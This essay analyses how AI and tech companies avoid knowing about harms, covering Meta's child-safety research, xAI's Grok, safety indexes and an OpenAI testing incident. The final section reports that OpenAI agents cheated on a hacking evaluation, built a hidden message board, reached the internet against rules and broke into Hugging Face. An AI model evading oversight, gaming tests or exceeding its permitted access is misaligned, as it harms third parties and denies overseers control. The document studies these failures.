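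In January 2024 Zuckerberg had told the Senate that Meta removes children under 13 if it finds them. Sattizahn said that much depended on the word "if". The promise requires less of Meta when the company puts less effort into finding such children. But ignorance is a limited defence. According to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, the judge in the states' federal case against Meta agreed that the company had not obtained parental consent in a way that satisfied the Act.

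Knowing about a harm also makes lawsuits more expensive. Suppose a company strongly suspects its product harms children, and a $50 million fix would prevent a lawsuit. If it does nothing, it has a 10% chance of losing one. The court would award $200 million if the company had never confirmed the harm, but $1 billion if it had confirmed the harm and carried on. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore $20 million if the company hasn't confirmed the harm and $100 million if it has. A company that cares only about money will refuse even a free study, because confirming the harm would lead it to spend $50 million on the fix, more than the $20 million it now expects to lose.

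### One written warning

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that a single email can have the same effect as the study in this example. If an employee warns the company in writing and the harm later occurs, the plaintiffs will probably find the warning in discovery and use it to prove that the company knew. This makes the company more likely to lose, so its lawyers have a reason to take the warning seriously when it arrives. In the invented numbers, one email raises the expected cost of doing nothing from $20 million to $100 million, which makes the fix worthwhile. Casper concludes that employees who see a danger should put it in writing.

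He also recognises that companies can respond by discouraging written warnings. FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, a guide for businesses, recommends phone calls or meetings when employees have certain concerns about products. Its example of a "bad" document is an email in which an engineer tells his supervisor about a potential liability in a design. The email is bad partly because of its wording and partly because it may show the company had notice of the danger. The guide also sensibly tells companies to deal promptly with any issue such a document raises, but employees who follow the first recommendation will leave fewer of these documents.

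An engineer who works on trains raised one of several objections to Casper's argument: written warnings can make companies too cautious. Trains regularly kill people, and he can always make them safer at some cost, but nobody wants to defend an email that calls a precaution too expensive for the life it would save. He said that after someone noted in an email that drivers could sound the horn more quietly than regulations allowed, manufacturers made the horns on new trains louder. He thought this annoyed everyone living near the tracks and saved nobody. Fear of a written warning can lead a company to reduce its legal risk without making anyone safer.

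Another critic doubted that the email adds much to the employee's later testimony. If a company discourages written records, it cannot easily persuade a jury that the lack of a record means the warning never happened, since the plaintiff will show the jury its policy. An employee who defies that policy may lose his job for little benefit. Others replied that managers can simply say they don't remember the conversation, and that whistleblowers keep copies of their messages for this reason. The reply seems stronger where the employee would be contradicting several senior colleagues.

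Innocent companies also have reason to discourage careless emails, because a plaintiff's lawyer can make an engineer's harmless guess look like an ignored warning. Fighting even a weak claim may cost millions, so the company may settle. A rule against speculation in email is therefore only modest evidence of deliberate ignorance. The evidence would be much stronger if the rule left employees no reliable way to report a danger in writing.

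Meta's history fits the pessimistic half of Casper's argument better. According to both witnesses, the company responded to its research being exposed by controlling the research. But the attempt to keep damaging material out of the files left a record, because researchers wrote to each other about what the lawyers had told them. Williams ordered Meta to hand over those messages.

### When choosing not to look counts as knowing

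The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to stop defendants from benefiting by staying ignorant. Under the Supreme Court's test in the fryer case, a defendant counts as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If true, Sattizahn's account of the survey would be strong evidence for both conditions. The first survey had already found psychological harm, so whoever removed the questions had good reason to expect more, and removing them was deliberate. The privilege rulings did not decide whether the test was met.

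The doctrine works as a deterrent only if courts apply it often enough. In the example above, let q be the probability that a court that rules against the company also finds it wilfully blind and awards the full $1 billion. The expected cost of ignorance, in millions of dollars, is then

0.1 × (200 + 800q) = 20 + 80q

This exceeds the $50 million cost of the fix only if q is above 37.5%. In practice, q may often be lower, because wilful blindness is hard to prove.

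Cheap searches could make ignorance harder to defend. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find out. His score for a fact is

(1 − error rate) / (1 + search time / reference time)

Suppose the reference time is one eight-hour working day. If staff need 30 days to find a fact in an archive, with an error rate of 5%, the company scores about 0.03. If an AI search tool finds it in a minute, with an error rate of 10%, the company scores about 0.90. A court that set the threshold at 0.5 would treat the company as knowing the fact only in the second case.

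Perrier suggests that declining to run such a query is a deliberate choice. This goes too far if nobody thought of running it, but his point is stronger when somebody proposes the query and somebody else refuses. Meta's survey already included the questions, so keeping them would have taken very little effort.

### Experiments on avoiding knowledge

People also avoid inconvenient facts when they have no lawyers to advise them. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had student volunteers choose between option A, which paid the chooser $6 and an anonymous partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the amounts, 74% picked B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would receive four more.

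In a second version, choosers still saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what their partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Of the 32 choosers, 44% didn't click. Among those whose partners' payments hadn't been swapped, only 38% picked the fair option.

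The two percentages for the fair option come from groups of 19 and 16 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found a smaller drop. On average, 40% of people avoided the information, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

Some people who don't click may be lazy or not care about the partner, rather than looking for an excuse. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to learn the consequences were about seven percentage points more generous than people who received the information automatically. This suggests that more generous people are more likely to look. But it doesn't explain why fewer people act generously overall when they can avoid knowing. Vu and colleagues think this is partly because ignorance lets people be selfish without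 feeling selfish.

The experiments involved small sums in a laboratory, and a company has legal motives that the students lacked. Still, if about two in five people avoid a free but unwelcome fact without being told to, a manager may avoid commissioning a study for the same reason and never mention it to anyone. A company can therefore be deliberately ignorant without anyone ordering it, but outsiders will rarely be able to prove it.

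### Missing research and forbidden research

Much of what Sattizahn and Savage described could have been neglect. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, but Savage said it hired nobody to study whether its VR software was safe for children until she took the job in 2022. Sattizahn said he was the only researcher working on integrity, Meta's term for preventing abuse, across all its VR software. Engineers on another team told him they did not examine the variables in their ranking algorithm, because they assumed the algorithm was good if engagement went up. These gaps could mean that Meta wanted to avoid learning about harm, or just that its attention was elsewhere.

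A company can also knowingly skip safety research for the sake of growth. Meta opened Horizon Worlds, its main social VR app, to children and to people on phones and computers. Sattizahn said he had asked for safety research first and that leaders told him they would launch without it to "boost user engagement." Nothing in that remark suggests they feared what the research would find.

Neglect cannot explain an instruction not to research or record something, because someone has to think of the question before forbidding it. If the purpose is to be able to deny knowledge later, the ignorance is deliberate. But that purpose needs evidence, since a lawyer may also stop a study to protect children's privacy or because the method is poor. The purpose is unclear in the case of Project Horton, a study that Meta approved and funded before somebody stopped it. Stopping it is hard to call neglect,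 but nobody gave a reason, and a budget cut would have looked the same to Savage.

It also matters whether lawyers intervene before or after a study is done. When lawyers told researchers to remove parts of an existing study, staff already knew the findings. The lawyers could at most keep those findings out of a report or away from executives who had not yet read them, which creates deniability for those executives and in court. Blocking a new study prevents even the researchers from learning what it would have found. The D.C. documents include both kinds of advice.

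Competition does little to explain such instructions. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony PlayStation and knew people from Google, said that every technology company makes compromises over schedules but that he had not heard of such deference to lawyers elsewhere. He is unlikely to have seen much of how other companies' lawyers behave. But if he is right, the pressure to launch quickly cannot be the main cause, because other companies face it too. Meta's experience with Haugen is a more likely cause.

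### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal standards for its AI chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. In one example of an acceptable reply, the chatbot tells a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of him is a masterpiece. The standards did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, but said the passages allowing romantic or sensual conversations with children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

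Deliberate ignorance is a poor explanation, because a company that wanted to deny knowing how its chatbots might talk to children would not have written examples and sent them to its lawyers for approval. A knowing trade-off fits better, because reviewers had a document that showed the risk and let the product proceed. Drift is also possible, since several departments can approve a long document while each assumes that another has checked the worst pages. The comments on those passages would show whether anyone objected and who answered.

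Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta make drift a less likely explanation for a related decision. According to a Reuters report on filings made public in January 2026, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for controls that let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. If this is accurate, the warnings reached senior leaders and someone overruled them.

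The same filings contain some evidence for a milder reading. According to another message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and according to meeting notes he wanted to emphasise choice and avoid censorship. He may have sincerely thought his staff's proposals were too strict. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. That January, shortly before the trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. One would expect this from a company making a trade-off that had become less favourable, but a company that had changed its mind about the danger would have done the same.

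In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal. The state had sued in 2023, mainly over child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and over Meta's public claims about safety, so the verdict does not settle why the company let minors use the chatbots. Zuckerberg's own messages from early 2024 would be better evidence of the reason than his employees' summaries of what he wanted.

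## xAI's Grok and how its practice compares with its rivals'

Elon Musk's company xAI published no safety document when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, whereas Meta had at least written down how its chatbots could talk to children. xAI competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for many of the same customers and engineers, so comparing the four companies may show how much of xAI's conduct competition can explain.

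### Grok 4 and the missing report

On 8 July 2025, the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, Musk said the chatbot was "too eager to please", and xAI launched Grok 4 that evening. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk and his team did not mention the episode in their hour-long demonstration.

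xAI also launched Grok 4 without a system card (or model card), the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

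Publishing a card was common practice by then, so leaving it out was a safety shortcut. xAI had also fallen short of a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and fifteen other companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. xAI released a draft in February 2025, said it would finish the policy within three months, and missed that deadline.

Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said it was reckless of xAI not to publish a report. He conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least did something to assess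 safety and document what they found.

Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. But he cited Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as examples of the usual practice, which he had little reason to do if he only wanted to promote OpenAI. Companies did not always follow that practice, though. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both recently released models before publishing their cards.

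xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on instructions it had given the chatbot, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison (2025) points out that these were missing from the set of instructions xAI had made public. He also passes on an observation by the programmer Ian Bicking, that a small change of instructions doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If so, the fault lay partly in how xAI had trained the model.

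### The documents that followed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release. At about the same time the company published its Risk Management Framework, which allowed it to deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. An essay on the AI Lab Watch blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that this benchmark has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control that the rule was meant to prevent.

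A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model card, xAI did not directly acknowledge that this broke the rule. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous skills and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

xAI measured the rate and published it, so deliberate ignorance can't explain this. Drift is also a poor explanation, because whoever wrote the justification had noticed the result. That person may have knowingly put the launch ahead of the rule or sincerely thought the number unimportant. The company's critic had a similar view of the benchmark, but if xAI considered its own limit meaningless, it should have replaced the limit before breaking it.

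xAI did replace the whole policy four months later. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) carries the date 30 December, two days before California's transparency law for large AI developers took effect, and states that it complies with that law. The law requires such developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than a new model's release, so a launch like Grok 4's would now probably be illegal.

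The later cards cover more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, includes tests for harmful manipulation as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, covers a model released in August 2026 and runs to about 40 pages, with sections on child safety and self-harm. The company now publishes model cards, but its safety rules still appear weak. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release.

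### The image scandal

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes girls, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

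xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. So did the European Commission, which wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's features, as European law requires of very large platforms.

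The scandal was foreseeable without sophisticated testing. xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for its image and video tool since August 2025, and rivals' image generators commonly refused to undress real people. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that in the weeks before the scandal Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on the image tool. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around that time.

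In February 2026, one former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because to him safety meant censorship. Both were unnamed and may hold grudges, but their remarks are consistent with Musk's public statements. When British politicians threatened to act over the images, he accused them of looking for an excuse for censorship. He responded to the claim that xAI had no safety team by saying safety was everyone's job there.

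### Harm as proof of loyalty

In one example from his 2020 essay "Motive Ambiguity", the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a factory manager who could stop the plant from poisoning the local water supply at no extra cost, but lets it happen as a signal to his superiors. They want to promote people who care only about the quarterly figures, and a manager who protects the water might care about that too.

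As an example with invented numbers, suppose a promotion is worth 10 to any manager. Guilt over poisoning the river subtracts 15 for a manager who cares about the river and 1 for an indifferent manager.

The manager who cares would get 10 − 15 = −5

The indifferent manager would get 10 − 1 = 9

Only an indifferent manager neglects the river, so the neglect shows his superiors that he is indifferent, which is what they wanted to know. This meets Spence's condition for an informative signal, but Spence's worker pays for his own education, while here most of the harm falls on the people who drink the water.

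Now suppose that neglecting the river also earns a bonus of 8. The manager who cares would get 10 + 8 − 15 = 3, so he neglects it too, and his superiors can't tell him from the manager who doesn't care. A harmful act is better proof of loyalty when it brings no other benefit. Most safety shortcuts are therefore poor signals of loyalty, because they save time or money and people would take them anyway.

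Mowshowitz's examples are hypothetical, so they do not show how often people behave like this. A manager who poisons a river for no benefit may also seem incompetent to his superiors, and companies that reward pointless damage hurt themselves. Ordinary trade-offs and mistakes are common enough that they should be the first explanation for any particular case.

Anna Salamon, who led the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, tentatively suggested in reply that organisations instead drop considerations to stay controllable. People who act on several goals at once are harder to predict, and an organisation needs predictable people to carry out a plan with many steps. Weighing profit against the river takes wisdom and a shared understanding, so it is much easier to forbid people to think about the river. She compares this to the advice that surgeons should not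 operate on their own children, because strong feelings make it harder to keep a steady hand.

In her account, nobody at the factory needs to be seeking promotion. Many employees may care about the river but have learned to set that feeling aside, and they discourage a colleague who cares openly because he disturbs them. She adds that managers tend to overvalue control because they can see what their own plans would achieve but not what other people are trying to do.

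Mowshowitz's account predicts that employees will reject even a precaution with no drawbacks when someone they want to impress is watching. Salamon expects them to avoid the subject even when nobody is watching, but thinks they may calmly accept a precaution once it becomes part of the plan, for example because a law requires it. xAI produced its new framework promptly, which fits Salamon's prediction, but ordinary legal compliance explains it equally well.

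### Disdain, belief or a shortage of staff

xAI advertises how few restrictions it imposes. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes its safeguards as "non-intrusive" and says the company does not restrict any legitimate use. This is a deliberate signal to customers who dislike being refused, and Microsoft and OpenAI, which both insisted that they had been careful, sent nothing like it. But xAI has never advertised a lack of testing. When critics noticed the missing report on Grok 4, the company's side said that it had run the tests.

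Weak restrictions attract users, so they are little evidence of anyone's loyalty. The unpublished test results fit Mowshowitz's pattern better. If xAI had already run the tests, as Hendrycks said, writing up the results would have taken little effort. But the results may have been embarrassing, or nobody may have had the job of writing them up. Showing that staff were signaling loyalty would require messages in which they rejected a precaution with no downside because of what Musk would think, and no such messages are public.

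Sincere disagreement explains more. Musk has said for years that training an AI to be politically correct teaches it to lie, which is dangerous in itself. Someone who believes that will remove filters in good faith. But the belief doesn't explain everything xAI did. Publishing a test result doesn't censor anyone, and a rule against undressing children has little to do with political correctness. Musk also doesn't think AI is harmless, and he seems to accept the risk. At Grok 4's launch, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

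A shortage of staff could explain the late documents. xAI began in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the company raised $20 billion in January 2026, during the image scandal. Hiring experienced researchers takes time, and some may not want to work there. Still, after three years, a company with that much money has few safety staff mainly because it has chosen to spend on other things.

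If CNN's account of Musk's complaints is right, a knowing trade-off and sincere disagreement both seem more likely than drift in the case of the image tool. Messages in which Musk explained why he objected to the restrictions would help to distinguish between the two.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says its index is meant to counterbalance competitive incentives by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

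The table gives the results for the five American-owned companies. The last column shows the point difference between the best and worst of them, calculated from the letter grades, or from the scores in the bottom row.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | 2.7 |
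| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | 1.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | 2.3 |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | 2.0 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade from D to F. Part of the fall may come from a change in the index, which added two indicators for current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. The first of these counted the image scandal against xAI. The experts also judged xAI's risk assessment on Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025, although the card for Grok 4.20 had come out two months before the evidence closed.

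The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent the companies a survey, which xAI did not return for the first time since the index began. That counted against xAI, because answering the survey is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company could do neither and still test its models thoroughly.

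Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Users can download and modify Mistral's models, so it can't control some safeguards that a closed company can. Its complaint is fair for some indicators, but an open developer can still publish a safety policy, and Mistral has none.

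### What the written policies contain

In December 2025, the testing organisation METR compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It recorded which of nine elements each policy contained, such as danger thresholds or conditions for stopping development. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all nine. xAI had six, and its policy lacked conditions for stopping development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

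xAI therefore came ninth of the twelve, ahead of only Nvidia and Naver with five elements each and Cohere with four. Even that may flatter it, because METR's list records only whether an element is present. xAI's rule that a model may lie up to half the time counts as a threshold, and its policy describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute criticises most companies for lacking numerical thresholds. xAI had one, and it was both lax and ineffective. Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the policies that METR compared.

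### What companies share and where they differ

Failings that all the companies share suggest common incentives, while differences in leadership, belief or resources are a likelier explanation for those found at only some. The index contains both kinds. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. The institute also says that no company ran human uplift trials, which measure whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, on the models it graded. However, its own evidence lists early results from one such outside trial for Google DeepMind. The trials are slow and expensive, and a company that skips them isn't at a disadvantage if its rivals skip them too. Four of the leading companies have also weakened their pledges to pause development, some by adding conditions that depend on what competitors do. These conditions are more direct evidence of common incentives,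 because in them the companies themselves refer to competition.

Companies can also fail in the same way for reasons other than incentives. The five companies' grades are closest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and all of them do badly. Competition may have left this work underfunded, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to do it. The grades also can't fall below F, which compresses the differences at the bottom.

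The companies differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B and xAI an F. This grade covers matters such as legal structure and whistleblower protection, which cost little compared with training a model. Even a company under heavy competitive pressure could afford them, so the gap probably reflects what the companies' leaders want.

The companies face different pressures. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which will pay for reliability, while xAI reaches many of its users through a social network where provocation attracts attention. A company that is behind may also gain more from rushing than the leader would. In the repeated game modeled by Cimpeanu and colleagues, even identical companies can settle on opposite choices.

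Changes within a single company are better evidence than differences between companies, because more stays the same. xAI rewrote its framework just before California's law took effect, with the same owner and presumably the same beliefs, so legal incentives changed at least its written policy. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the experts noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership. This suggests that the new leadership made the difference, but Meta also had to prepare for the same new laws, so the two causes are hard to separate.

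### Disclosure and the curve

A good grade for disclosure doesn't prove that a company is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-scoring companies in the index, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A secretive company might in principle be more careful than either.

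xAI's silence about its test results is still some evidence that it had nothing reassuring to publish. If publishing had no drawbacks and nobody could lie, the company with the best results would publish them. The second best would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. In reality, publishing takes staff time and can help people suing the company, so a silent company may have decent results. But xAI faced public accusations that it had done no safety work at all, which gave it a strong reason to release any reassuring results it had.

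A more radical objection is that even the best company gets too much credit. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that observers judge Anthropic only relative to its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a normal industry, nobody would praise the restraint of a company that knowingly took such a risk.

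The index partly avoids this problem because its experts grade against absolute standards. They gave Anthropic a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. News reports about the index tend to emphasise the ranking, though, and a company can rank first even if its grades are poor.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that careless companies will fail because they are incompetent. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing played down a flaw in the 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths, yet both are still among the largest companies in their industries. These examples show that cutting corners needn't ruin a company, but because both firms survived, they can't show how often companies benefit from it.

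## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 2026

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second for safety in July 2026. That same month, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had not been told to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities.

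On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for the warnings its staff received. Outsiders can use it to trace who knew what before the attack, but they have only the company's own account.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI let the agents install software from a shared internal service. In May, some began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

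| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to an ExploitGym test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the shared service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
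| 7 July | The leaders responsible had not grasped what the message board meant | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the test and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |

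OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July is good evidence that the people who asked it did not know their own agents were responsible for the break-in.

The responders who handled the June alarm knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, when the shared service failed a week later, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That wording could mean that nobody told the leaders, or that somebody did and they didn't understand why it mattered.

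The gap mattered because the training of the research model behind most of the attack overlapped with the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one training run. Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. Fixing the known security flaws could not remove behaviour the model had already learned. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access and a new message board. A leader who understood the first board might have asked what the models had learned from it before restarting the tests.

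OpenAI described its missed chances differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post for a wider audience, it wrote "should" instead of "could" and also acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Legally, saying that a company should have responded to a danger is close to admitting negligence.

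### Two ideas from the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damage to seals of this kind since 1981. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research suspecting that NASA managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

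Vaughan's first idea, the normalisation of deviance, describes how that belief persisted despite the evidence. The joint's designers had expected no damage to the seals. When a shuttle came back with some, engineers formally acknowledged the problem, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew again, and its safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. They compared the next instance of damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. After several rounds, they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

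Her second idea is structural secrecy. In a large organisation, people specialise, work in separate offices and summarise their findings for superiors, so knowledge gets lost even if nobody hides anything. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

Structural secrecy fits OpenAI's timeline well. One team saw the board and the forbidden internet access in May, and the on-call staff learned about the board in June. The leaders who handled the July compromise apparently did not have either piece of information in a form that showed them why it mattered.

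A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose a fact has to pass through four people to reach a leader, and each of them passes it on with a probability of 70%. The leader hears of it with a probability of

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

If the leader needs three such facts from three different teams to understand the danger, the probability that all of them arrive is

0.24³ ≈ 1.4%

If a single person in each team reported directly to the leader, the chance would be 0.7³, or about 34%. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because someone who has heard one worrying fact is more likely to recognise and pass on the next. But it shows why OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident response could help, even if its staff don't become more careful.

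The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker. OpenAI's staff let the message board continue at least twice, but these occasions were a month apart and may have involved different people. The on-call staff in June were seeing it for the first time, so they can't have grown used to it.

The responders may have been used to cheating in general, though. OpenAI says reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its testers didn't intend, is a common problem in training and evaluations, and that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Agents swapping notes might therefore have looked like one more case. Tracing the alarm to ExploitGym may also have reassured them, since a hacking test would normally produce signs of hacking. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the responders' messages.

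The response on 5 July doesn't look like habituation. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service down and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It correctly treated the compromise as a flaw to fix, and restarted the tests two days later.

The burden of proof is another similarity with Challenger. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but some who objected that night felt they had to prove it was unsafe. At OpenAI in June, the test continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the company's new rules, responders to the most severe alarms are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so if it had been rated that severe, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack.

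### The emails to executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

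This fits a knowing trade-off, because the warning reached people who could act on it and they gave speed as their reason for carrying on. The case closely matches the invented example of an executive who answers a researcher's warning with a deadline.

The warning also covered automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used these on many training runs and on most of its own staff's work with coding agents, but it did not run them on the ExploitGym tests, where their absence proved important. By the company's own practice elsewhere, this was a safety shortcut. OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking to measure how well the models could hack, but monitoring the models' reasoning would not have spoiled the measurement.

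OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it has improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the versions available in June might have done worse.

The emails support only limited conclusions. The New York Times has seen them but does not name the executives or give exact dates. It reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, but this doesn't show that either wrote the reply. The employees are anonymous, and the newspaper discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

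It is also unclear what danger the executives thought they were accepting. An executive who hears that monitoring is limited might expect to miss some cheating on a test, but not imagine hundreds of agents attacking another company. So a warning about a missing safeguard is only partial evidence that the executives consciously disregarded a substantial risk. The full emails would show whether the employees had mentioned escapes.

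The release schedule may not explain the July tests well either. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended directly on testing it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. A deadline for one model could have hurried the tests of both, but nobody has shown that it did, or that the schedule influenced the decision to restart on 7 July.

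OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its development. In this reply, he did not dispute that the exchange took place or explain why the executives answered as they did.

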